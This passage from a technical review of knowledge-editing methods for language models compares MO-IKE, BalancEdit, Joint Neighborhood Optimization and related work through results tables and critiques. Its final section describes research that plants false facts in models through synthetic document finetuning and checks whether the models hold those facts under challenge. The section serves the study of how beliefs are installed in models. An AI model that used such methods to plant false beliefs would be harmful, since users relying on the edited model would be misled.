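| Llama 3.2 3B | IKE | 78.0 | 68.0 | 52.0 |
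| | DR-IKE | 85.0 | 77.0 | 34.7 |
| | MO-IKE | 92.0 | 79.0 | 57.7 |
| Mistral 7B | IKE | 58.0 | 81.3 | 60.0 |
| | DR-IKE | 74.7 | 88.3 | 42.3 |
| | MO-IKE, trained on Mistral | 80.1 | 90.7 | 65.0 |
| | MO-IKE, trained on Llama | 81.0 | 89.3 | 65.7 |

On Llama, MO-IKE had higher generality than DR-IKE in the single run but lower generality in the five-run average, so there is no good evidence that it improves generality on that model. MO-IKE's locality in the single run was also almost six points below its average, so a difference of a few points between single runs is weak evidence that one method is better.

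The last two rows show that a selection program trained on Llama worked as well on Mistral as one trained on Mistral. It had apparently learned which examples make a good prompt in general. Someone could therefore train it on a small, free model and use it with an expensive one.

MO-IKE's advantage over DR-IKE is less certain than the tables suggest. Nafee and colleagues had reported a locality of 61 for DR-IKE on the same Llama model, which is close to MO-IKE's 63.4. Three researchers worked on both papers, but the MO-IKE paper doesn't explain why DR-IKE scored so much lower in its tests.

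IKE also did unusually badly in this comparison. Its edit success was 78.0 on Llama and 58.0 on Mistral, whereas Zheng and colleagues had measured 100 on GPT-J. *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (Youssef, Seifert and Schlötterer, 2026) also reports 100 on all four models tested. With ordinary IKE prompts, it reports a generality of 99.3 and a locality of 84.4 on Llama 3 8B, while MO-IKE scored only 77.7 and 67.3 on the similar Llama 3.1 8B. The set-ups differ, but a well-implemented IKE might be a much stronger baseline than the one MO-IKE beat.

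### What the penalties contributed

To see how much each penalty mattered, Wang and colleagues trained MO-IKE on Llama 3.2 3B with different rewards. These are again single runs.

| Penalties in the reward | Edit success | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3 | 77.0 | 50.0 |
| Failed rewordings | 92.0 | 79.0 | 52.0 |
| Failed neighbouring facts | 86.0 | 71.0 | 57.7 |
| Both | 92.0 | 79.0 | 57.7 |

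Even without penalties, MO-IKE's locality was 15 points higher than DR-IKE's 34.7. About two thirds of the 23-point gain in the single run therefore came from changes other than the penalties, including choosing among all three kinds of example, learning when to stop and comparing prompts in groups. In a separate test, choosing among all three kinds gave better results on every goal than choosing only RETAIN examples.

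Adding the rewording penalty to the neighbouring-fact penalty raised edit success from 86 to 92 and generality from 71 to 79, with no loss of locality. Wang and colleagues suggest that a reward with more goals varies more within a group, which gives the program more to learn from. A simpler explanation is that edit success and generality both require the new answer. With only the neighbouring-fact penalty, preservation influences the reward as much as editing does, and the rewording penalty shifts the balance back towards editing. Some of the six-point gain in edit success could also be due to chance.

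The size of the penalties mattered little. When Wang and colleagues raised either weight from 1 to 100, locality stayed at 57.7. GRPO's scaling helps explain this. In the earlier group of eight prompts, setting $\lambda_L = 100$ would change the lower reward from 0 to $-99$, but the advantages would still be 1.73 and $-0.58$. As in NaKE, rescaling largely cancels the weight a user chooses. The weights affect the balance only when prompts in the same group fail different tests.

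### A penalty without a limit

Wang and colleagues derive their reward from a constrained problem, in which the program should maximise edit success while keeping each kind of failure below a limit. With $J_E$ for the expected edit success, $J_k$ for the expected rate of failure $k$ and $d_k$ for its limit, the Lagrangian form is

$$\max\; J_E - \sum_k \lambda_k(J_k - d_k)$$

MO-IKE keeps each $\lambda_k$ fixed, so $\lambda_kd_k$ is a constant that doesn't affect which prompts are best, and the limit $d_k$ disappears from the problem. To enforce the limits, training would have to raise $\lambda_k$ whenever failures exceeded $d_k$. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they optimise a combined reward and do not solve the constrained problem.

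A user therefore can't require a locality of at least 80. Adjusting the weights during training might not reach that level either, because a hundredfold increase had no effect. The available examples or the model itself may limit how high locality can go.

### Why locality stays near 60

Across five models, MO-IKE's locality on CounterFact ranged from 54.7 to 67.3. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the inherent limits of learning from a prompt, but results from Youssef and colleagues suggest that prompts can do better. They report high scores for ordinary IKE and still higher ones for a method that replaces the examples with a few special markers around the new fact. They train the vectors for these markers so that the model responds to the edited question as it would after a full IKE prompt, and to neighbouring questions as it would with no edit.

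On Llama 3 8B, this gave an edit success of 100 and a locality of 88.6, compared with 89.4 for the unedited model. In a test on Qwen2.5 7B, the prompts averaged 58 tokens instead of 959. However, training the markers requires access to the model's internals, which MO-IKE doesn't need.

Poor RETAIN examples may be part of MO-IKE's problem. The successful prompt in the Ivanov-Vano case states that Roger Vitrac, a French playwright, spoke Russian, so the example doesn't show the model keeping a true fact. It may help with Smirnov only because it adds the word "Russian" to the prompt. The likelihood test would count this as successful preservation, since it compares only "Russian" with "French". A test with neighbouring people who speak other languages would be more informative.

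The results are also uncertain because the test sets were small. Wang and colleagues used 300 facts from CounterFact and 100 each from ZsRE and WikiDataCounterfact. On ZsRE, MO-IKE's locality was 22 and IKE's was 19, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On WikiDataCounterfact, MO-IKE had higher locality than DR-IKE (47 against 33) but lower edit success (80 against 86) and generality (59 against 68). On UniEdit, a more varied collection of 311,000 edits, MO-IKE had the highest locality of the five methods tested, but its score was only 14.3.

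### What a frozen model does and doesn't guarantee

A frozen model behaves exactly as before whenever the editing prompt is absent, so deleting the prompt undoes the edit. No number of edits can cause the kind of collapse that repeated weight changes cause.

Old facts can also remain available alongside new ones. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-J a series of dated facts, such as the team an athlete played for in successive years. After the last update, the oldest fact kept 88 per cent of its original probability with IKE and 0.08 per cent with ROME.

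The guarantee doesn't cover questions asked with the prompt in place. If $C$ is the editing prompt, the edited model's answer is $f(C, x)$, which can differ from $f(x)$ for any question $x$. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested IKE on ZsRE with Llama 2 7B and found an edit success of 99.6 but a locality of 64.1. Wang and colleagues did not test general capability with MO-IKE's prompts in place, so the prompts' effect on tasks such as arithmetic is unknown.

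Edits can also interfere with one another inside a prompt. Youssef and colleagues placed 100 other edits between the relevant edit and the question. With their special markers, Llama 3 still gave the new answer every time, but its locality fell from 90.2 to 74.8. Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAKE* that edited models may also return to their old answers in long or noisy conversations, or when a user expresses doubt.

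MO-IKE also adds time to each question. On Llama 3.2 3B, an answer took 0.92 seconds on average, including 0.81 seconds to select the examples.

Zheng and colleagues suggest storing the edits in an external memory and adding a prompt only when a question concerns an edited fact. All other questions would go to the unchanged model. Keeping unrelated answers the same then depends on correctly recognising which questions an edit should affect. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) uses this approach for models that handle images as well as text.

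## Deciding how far an edit should reach: BalancEdit and Joint Neighborhood Optimization

MO-IKE and the editors before it start from two lists, one of answers that should change and one of answers that should stay the same. These lists are hard to draw up for most real updates, because a new fact changes some related facts but not others.

The questions below concern an edit that changes the basketball player LeBron James's team from the Cleveland Cavaliers to the Los Angeles Lakers. The first four come from *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, by Huang, Liu and colleagues.

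| Question | Before the edit | After the edit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which city is his team based in? | Cleveland | Los Angeles | must follow |
| What is his team's home arena? | Rocket Mortgage FieldHouse | Crypto.com Arena | must follow |
| Which team drafted him? | Cavaliers | Cavaliers | must stay |
| What is his nationality? | American | American | must stay |
| Where does he live? | near Cleveland | probably Los Angeles | disputable |
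| Has he ever played for the Cavaliers? | yes | yes or no | disputable |

The last answer is "yes" if the edit was made because James changed teams, but may be "no" if it corrects a mistake. Most players live near their team, but the edit doesn't guarantee that James does.

Huang and colleagues made this edit with several editors, and the model gave the right team every time. But after the ROME edit, the model failed to update the team's location, which it still gave as Cleveland, and it wrongly changed the team that had drafted James to the Lakers.

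### Ripple effects and the RippleEdits test

In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) use "ripple effects" to mean the further changes that an edit requires. Some edits have many more than others. Moving Rome to France would change the Colosseum's country and many other facts, while giving the musician Prince a new sibling would change only a few facts about his family.

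Their test set, RippleEdits, has 4,000 edits: 2,000 recent facts from Wikidata, 1,000 false facts about randomly chosen subjects and 1,000 false facts about popular ones. The researchers wrote rules for each of 54 relations that specify which other relations depend on it. The rules produce about 19 to 27 questions per edit, all within two steps of the edited fact.

The table shows four of the six kinds of question, with invented examples for the James edit. The scores are for GPT-2 XL, averaged over the three groups of edits.

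| What the question tests | Example | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | Is James on the Lakers' roster? | 39.1 | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| The new fact plus a fact about the new answer | Which city is James's team based in? | 17.0 | 37.9 | 35.3 |
| A fact about someone else plus the new fact | Which team does Bronny James's father play for? | 13.6 | 37.7 | 39.1 |
| Other facts about the subject, which should stay | What is James's nationality? | 34.4 | 37.6 | 39.1 |

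The fifth kind uses another name for the subject, and its scores were at least 86.8 in every setting. The sixth checks that the model still gives other correct answers, as NaKE's tests do.

Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits, and only questions for which the model knew the necessary facts before the edit, so failed edits and gaps in the model's knowledge don't explain the low scores.

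With ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on logical consequences was 53.8 for random subjects but 5.5 for popular ones, probably because more facts depend on a popular subject.

Among 200 failures of LLaMA 7B after ROME edits, the model kept the original answer in only 20.5 per cent. In 45 per cent it gave no real answer, with replies such as "unknown", and in the rest it named something wrong or wrote unrelated text. Putting the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that" scored 29 points higher than ROME on this model.

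### When the right outcome is unclear

Rules like those in RippleEdits work best when one fact strictly implies another. Cohen and colleagues note that a change of team might affect the footballer Lionel Messi's country of residence, but the change alone doesn't establish that he has moved to another country.

*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) argues that such cases are common. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, they could both be American, both Canadian, or both some other nationality. If an edit says that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, it doesn't specify the new home. Philosophers have studied belief revision for decades without agreeing on a general rule for choosing among the possibilities.

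Deliberately false edits make the problem worse. If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, Italy is clearly the right country, but it is unclear whether someone built the tower there or moved it. The editor usually receives one sentence with no source or explanation, so it has no basis for choosing between these histories.

Some consequences of an edit are also only probable. Learning that a new species is a vertebrate should change the estimated chance that it is venomous, but experts may disagree about how much. A test that accepts only one answer would penalize a model for reasonable uncertainty.

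To get a clear standard, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world from Wikidata entities. In this world, a person who studied at a certain architecture school is likely, but not certain, to be an architect. They trained a language model from scratch on sentences about this world and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. The Bayesian model calculates how probable each related statement should be after an edit. The edited language model's probabilities consistently differed from these values.

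This method can score disputable facts fairly only where someone has specified how facts depend on one another. For ordinary facts, a sensible compromise would be to leave disputable ones out of both lists or accept a range of answers.

### Storing the reach with the edit

Editors that keep new facts in an external memory must decide whether a stored edit applies to each question. SERAC (2022) trains a classifier to make this decision and passes matching questions to a second, smaller model. For each edit, GRACE (2023) stores a key, which is the vector that enters a chosen layer, and a replacement for that layer's output. It uses the replacement only when a new input lies within a set distance, or radius, of the key.

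GRACE's small radius protects other answers but misses many rewordings, which explains its low generality in the 10,000-edit test described earlier. The 2024 paper that introduced WISE calls the wider problem an impossible triangle, because existing methods could not achieve edit success, generality and locality together over a long series of edits. WISE tries to achieve all three by choosing, for each question, between the original weights and an edited copy.

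### BalancEdit: a different radius for each fact

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *BalancEdit*, edit models that answer questions about images. They object that GRACE treats all facts as having a similar reach. An edit to one cat's name should affect only pictures of that cat, while an edit to the name of its breed should affect pictures of every cat of that breed. BalancEdit therefore gives each fact its own radius.

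Each entry in its memory has a key $k$, a retrained copy $v_k$ of one layer, and a radius $\epsilon_k$. If $h$ is the vector entering that layer, $f$ the original layer and $k$ the nearest stored key, the output is

$$\begin{cases} v_k(h) & \text{if } d(h,k) \le \epsilon_k \\ f(h) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $d$ is the distance between two vectors. To set the radius, BalancEdit makes two examples. The positive one keeps the image and rewords the question, so the edit should cover it. The negative one replaces the image with a plain black picture, so the edit should not. The radius lies between their distances from the key:

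$$\epsilon_k = \alpha\,d(\text{positive},k) + (1-\alpha)\,d(\text{negative},k)$$

(The paper's main text swaps the two weights, but this version, from its appendix, matches the experiments.) If the distances are 2 and 10, the radius is 8.4 with $\alpha = 0.2$, the value used for MiniGPT-4. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.5 reduces the radius to 6, so a related picture at a distance of 7 would no longer get the new answer.

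To test the trade-off, Guo and colleagues built OKEDIT, which has 5,046 test edits with ten rewordings and ten related images each. Its locality questions use images that resemble the edited one but call for a different answer, whereas those in the older MMEDIT set are chosen at random. For example, if an edit makes the model call HP computers Lenovo, the model should still call a Dell computer a Dell.

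The table shows results on OKEDIT with MiniGPT-4. The harmonic mean covers the two kinds of generality and locality.

| Editor | Edit success | Generality, reworded question | Generality, new image | Locality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 99.7 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 5.5 | 14.9 |
| IKE | 99.7 | 97.8 | 99.8 | 17.5 | 38.7 |
| MEND | 94.4 | 90.8 | 95.4 | 36.2 | 61.1 |
| GRACE | 87.8 | 28.3 | 29.5 | 100.0 | 37.8 |
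| BalancEdit | 100.0 | 99.9 | 76.5 | 53.1 | 71.6 |

BalancEdit had the best balance, though it still changed nearly half of the answers that should have stayed the same. On a second model, BLIP-2 OPT, its harmonic mean was 71.9, compared with 51.7 for MEND. On the easier MMEDIT, with MiniGPT-4, it led MEND by less than three points.

BalancEdit's results depend heavily on $\alpha$, which trades generality against locality. At $\alpha = 0$, generality on new images was 95.2 and locality was 16.3. At $\alpha = 1$, they were 24.2 and 100. Someone still has to choose $\alpha$, and Guo and colleagues did so for each model with the help of five unrelated examples.

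It is less clear that the radius captures how far each edit should reach. The formula uses the image and the question but not the new answer, and the black picture is the same for every edit. Neither example shows whether a new name belongs to one cat or to a whole breed. The paper also doesn't compare BalancEdit with a single, well-chosen radius for all facts, so some of its advantage over GRACE may come from a larger radius or from retraining a layer.

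Replacing the black picture with a randomly chosen unrelated example lowered the harmonic mean from 71.6 to 64.1 on MiniGPT-4. A white picture worked about as well as a black one.

Stored edits can also interfere with one another. Locality was 46.3 after 50 consecutive edits, compared with 54.4 when edits were made separately, while generality hardly changed. Each new entry can require another copy of the layer, so memory use grows with the number of edits. An edit took 8 seconds, about a quarter of GRACE's time.

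Using a radius also doesn't enable the model to infer an edit's consequences. The radius determines whether a question gets the edited layer, but that layer has learned only the new answer. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that if Elon Musk became head of X, BalancEdit would have difficulty updating the answer to "Which social app is headed by the leader of SpaceX?" For the James edit, a question about the team's city might get "Cleveland" if it falls outside the radius, or "Lakers" if it falls inside.

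### Adding one neighbouring fact to the loss

Editors that change weights can protect specific neighbouring facts by including them in the objective. *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing* (Baghel, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) calls a failed edit "UnderEdit" and one that also changes neighbouring facts "OverEdit". In one example, the edit changes the iPad's maker from Apple to Honda, but the iPhone 11's maker should still be Apple.

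Baghel and colleagues add one term to the loss with which ROME, MEMIT and PMET search for $\delta$, the change to the model's internal vector that makes the new answer likely:

$$L(\delta) = L_{\text{usual}}(\delta) - \log P_\delta(\text{Apple} \mid \text{iPhone 11 is produced by})$$

A vector that made "Honda" likely after any product would now have a high loss, so the search tends to find one that changes the answer only for the iPad.

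The table shows results on CounterFact for MEMIT with and without the extra term. A success here requires the right answer to rank first.

| Model | Extra term | Edit success | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | no | 99 | 38 | 52 |
| GPT-2 XL | yes | 99 | 36 | 86 |
| GPT-J | no | 99 | 79 | 63 |
| GPT-J | yes | 99 | 75 | 81 |

A single neighbour thus raised locality by 34 points on one model and 18 on the other, and lowered generality by 2 to 4 points. PMET showed the same pattern on both models. On Llama 2, however, the extra term made PMET's results much worse. Edit success fell from 96 to 62, locality fell from 70 to 26, and perplexity rose from 31 to over 1,400. The researchers suspect something in how Llama 2 was trained but did not identify the cause.

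To remedy UnderEdit, they rerun the editor on the same facts until the weights produce nearly the same effect as $\delta$. With MEMIT on GPT-2 XL, four rounds raised edit success from 79.0 to 99.7 but lowered locality from 75.0 to 68.7. Repeating an edit can make OverEdit worse, so they tested the two remedies together.

### Joint Neighborhood Optimization

The extra term protects neighbours but doesn't help an edit carry over to the facts that follow from it. Huang and colleagues propose Joint Neighborhood Optimization (JNO), which is designed to do both.

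They first measured how existing editors treat the facts around an edit. After single edits to GPT-J, five editors updated an average of 62.5 per cent of the facts that should have changed too, and damaged 64.7 per cent of those that should have stayed the same. That damage rate is surprisingly high, given that AlphaEdit kept 79 per cent of the subject's other attributes in NaKE's tests on the same model. The result therefore depends heavily on which neighbours a test includes and how it scores them.

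Damage was more common when the preserved facts had keys close to the edited key or to each other. The edit carried over to its consequences best when their keys were moderately close to the edited key. When the keys were very close but the facts needed different answers, the changes interfered with each other. These are correlations, since nobody varied the distances experimentally.

JNO turns the two patterns into penalties. For each edit, it collects facts that must follow and facts that must stay. Let $i = 0$ be the edit and $i = 1, \dots, m$ the facts that must follow, with keys $k_i$ and new answers $y_i^*$. JNO searches for all their values $v_i$ together by minimising

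$$\sum_i -\log P(y_i^* \mid v_i) \;+\; 1.2\sum_i (1+d_i)\,\|v_i - Wk_i\|^2 \;+\; 0.9\sum_{i<j} s_{ij}\,\|v_i - v_j\|^2$$

The first term makes the new answers likely. The second keeps each value near its original, with a heavier penalty if the key resembles that of a preserved fact. Here $d_i$ is the largest overlap with any preserved key, on a scale from 0 to 1. The third term keeps the values of similar keys close together, with

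$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\|k_i-k_j\|^2+\epsilon}$$

where the small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

The third term makes sense because one matrix has to produce all the values. If two keys are 0.1 apart and their values must be 1 apart, the matrix has to stretch the difference between the keys tenfold, which may take a large weight change. On Llama 3, including this term made the actual weight change 19 per cent smaller.

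The second term reflects a problem already seen with AlphaEdit. The more a key overlaps with a preserved key, the larger the update needed to change its value without changing the preserved key's value. JNO's penalty grows far more slowly than that update, since $1 + d_i$ only doubles as the overlap rises from 0 to 1. The preserved facts enter the objective only through $d_i$, so no term directly requires James to remain American.

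Before changing any weights, JNO checks the plan. It rejects the edit if the loss exceeds 1.4, which corresponds to an average probability of about 25 per cent per token, for the main fact or for more than one of the consequences. Otherwise, it writes all the values into the model with AlphaEdit's update.

### What JNO gained

The table shows results for Llama 3 8B after 839 edits from the popular part of RippleEdits, applied in batches of ten. All the editors received the same neighbouring facts. SAKE steers the model's internal vectors without changing its weights.

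| Editor | Edit success | Logical consequences | Reasoning | Other name | Other attributes | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 95.2 | 58.3 | 38.9 | 61.1 | 43.5 | 37.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 99.2 | 60.5 | 43.2 | 62.6 | 55.7 | 41.4 |
| SAKE | 99.1 | 62.5 | 49.3 | 66.4 | 58.7 | 49.7 |
| JNO, no rejections | 98.9 | 66.4 | 52.5 | 67.7 | 66.5 | 57.2 |
| JNO | 96.2 | 72.1 | 58.2 | 73.3 | 72.4 | 63.8 |

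JNO improved the scores for both the consequences and the preserved facts, but its edit success fell by about three points because it rejected some edits. Rejecting only 31 of the 839 edits raised the other scores by about six points each. Even if every rejected edit had gone from a score of 0 to 100, the average would have risen by only 3.7 points, so the rest of the gain presumably came from less damage to the other edits in the series. A version that retried the rejected edits without their consequences had an edit success of 99.1, and its other scores were only slightly below JNO's.

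The joint planning itself also clearly improved the scores. With MEMIT's update in place of AlphaEdit's and the same neighbouring facts added, JNO's penalties raised the score for logical consequences from 61.6 to 69.7 and the score for other attributes from 46.5 to 69.2. Removing the second term from full JNO lowered the score for other attributes from 72.4 to 56.1. But that test removed the whole penalty on the size of the change, so it doesn't show how much the overlap $d_i$ contributed.

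The gains were smaller on the standard tests. After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3, JNO scored 76.6 on likelihood-based locality, compared with 75.0 for the best other editor, and its edit success was about a point lower.

JNO must be given the right neighbours. It uses the rules of *ChainEdit* (2025), which derives consequences from patterns in Wikidata, to find the facts that must follow from an edit. RippleEdits also builds its questions from Wikidata rules. Huang and colleagues did not use the test questions to build the neighbourhoods, but the two cover the same types of relation. The scores therefore show that JNO can install consequences it is given, but they are weaker evidence that the model can work out others. Adding consequences two steps away raised the scores by only about half a point and increased the time per edit from 6.3 to 10.5 seconds.

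Scores fall gradually as mistakes in the lists increase. Replacing 30 per cent of the neighbours with facts from other edits lowered the score for logical consequences from 72.1 to 64.8 and the score for other answers from 63.8 to 53.5. A language model used to check samples of the real lists classified about 90 per cent of the neighbourhoods as valid. The checking model could label a fact "ambiguous", but JNO has no such category. If James's home is on the list of facts that must follow, the objective raises the probability of "Los Angeles" as far as the other terms allow, even though the edit makes that answer probable at most.

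### How deeply an edited fact takes hold

RippleEdits tests consequences with direct questions, but a fact can also matter in a task that doesn't mention it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested such cases with 24 false facts and Llama 3.3 70B. For the false fact that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They also checked whether the model kept to the false fact when someone challenged it.

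They compared a persuasive prompt, AlphaEdit, and synthetic document finetuning, which trains the model on tens of thousands of generated articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the fact as true.

AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often installing one aspect or consequence of a fact without the rest. The prompt influenced the model's work on related tasks, but the model often gave up the fact when challenged, for example when a second model argued against it over four turns. Models trained on synthetic documents applied the facts to related tasks and usually maintained them in such arguments, unless the facts contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

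The comparison puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage because each fact came with several paragraphs of background, which the researchers had to split into single-sentence edits, whereas AlphaEdit is usually tested on changing one short answer. Training on synthetic documents also takes far more work, with 40,000 documents for each fact. A later study, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), tried to reduce the work per fact by training models to absorb facts stated in a prompt, using 200 to 500 documents for each training fact. This worked better than prompting an ordinary model, but the models still did not stick to the facts when someone argued against them.

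These results mean that a high score on short prompts is weak evidence that an edited model will use the new fact in other tasks. A model that completes "LeBron James plays for the" correctly may still name Cleveland when asked to plan a fan's trip to his next home game. A fair test would include such tasks and follow-up questions that express doubt.

Such a test would also need to check that the fact doesn't appear where it is irrelevant. Slocum and colleagues found that training on synthetic documents installed facts most deeply, but without precautions the models also brought up the new fact in answers to unrelated questions. To reduce this, they put a marker before each document and mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages as a preservation set.
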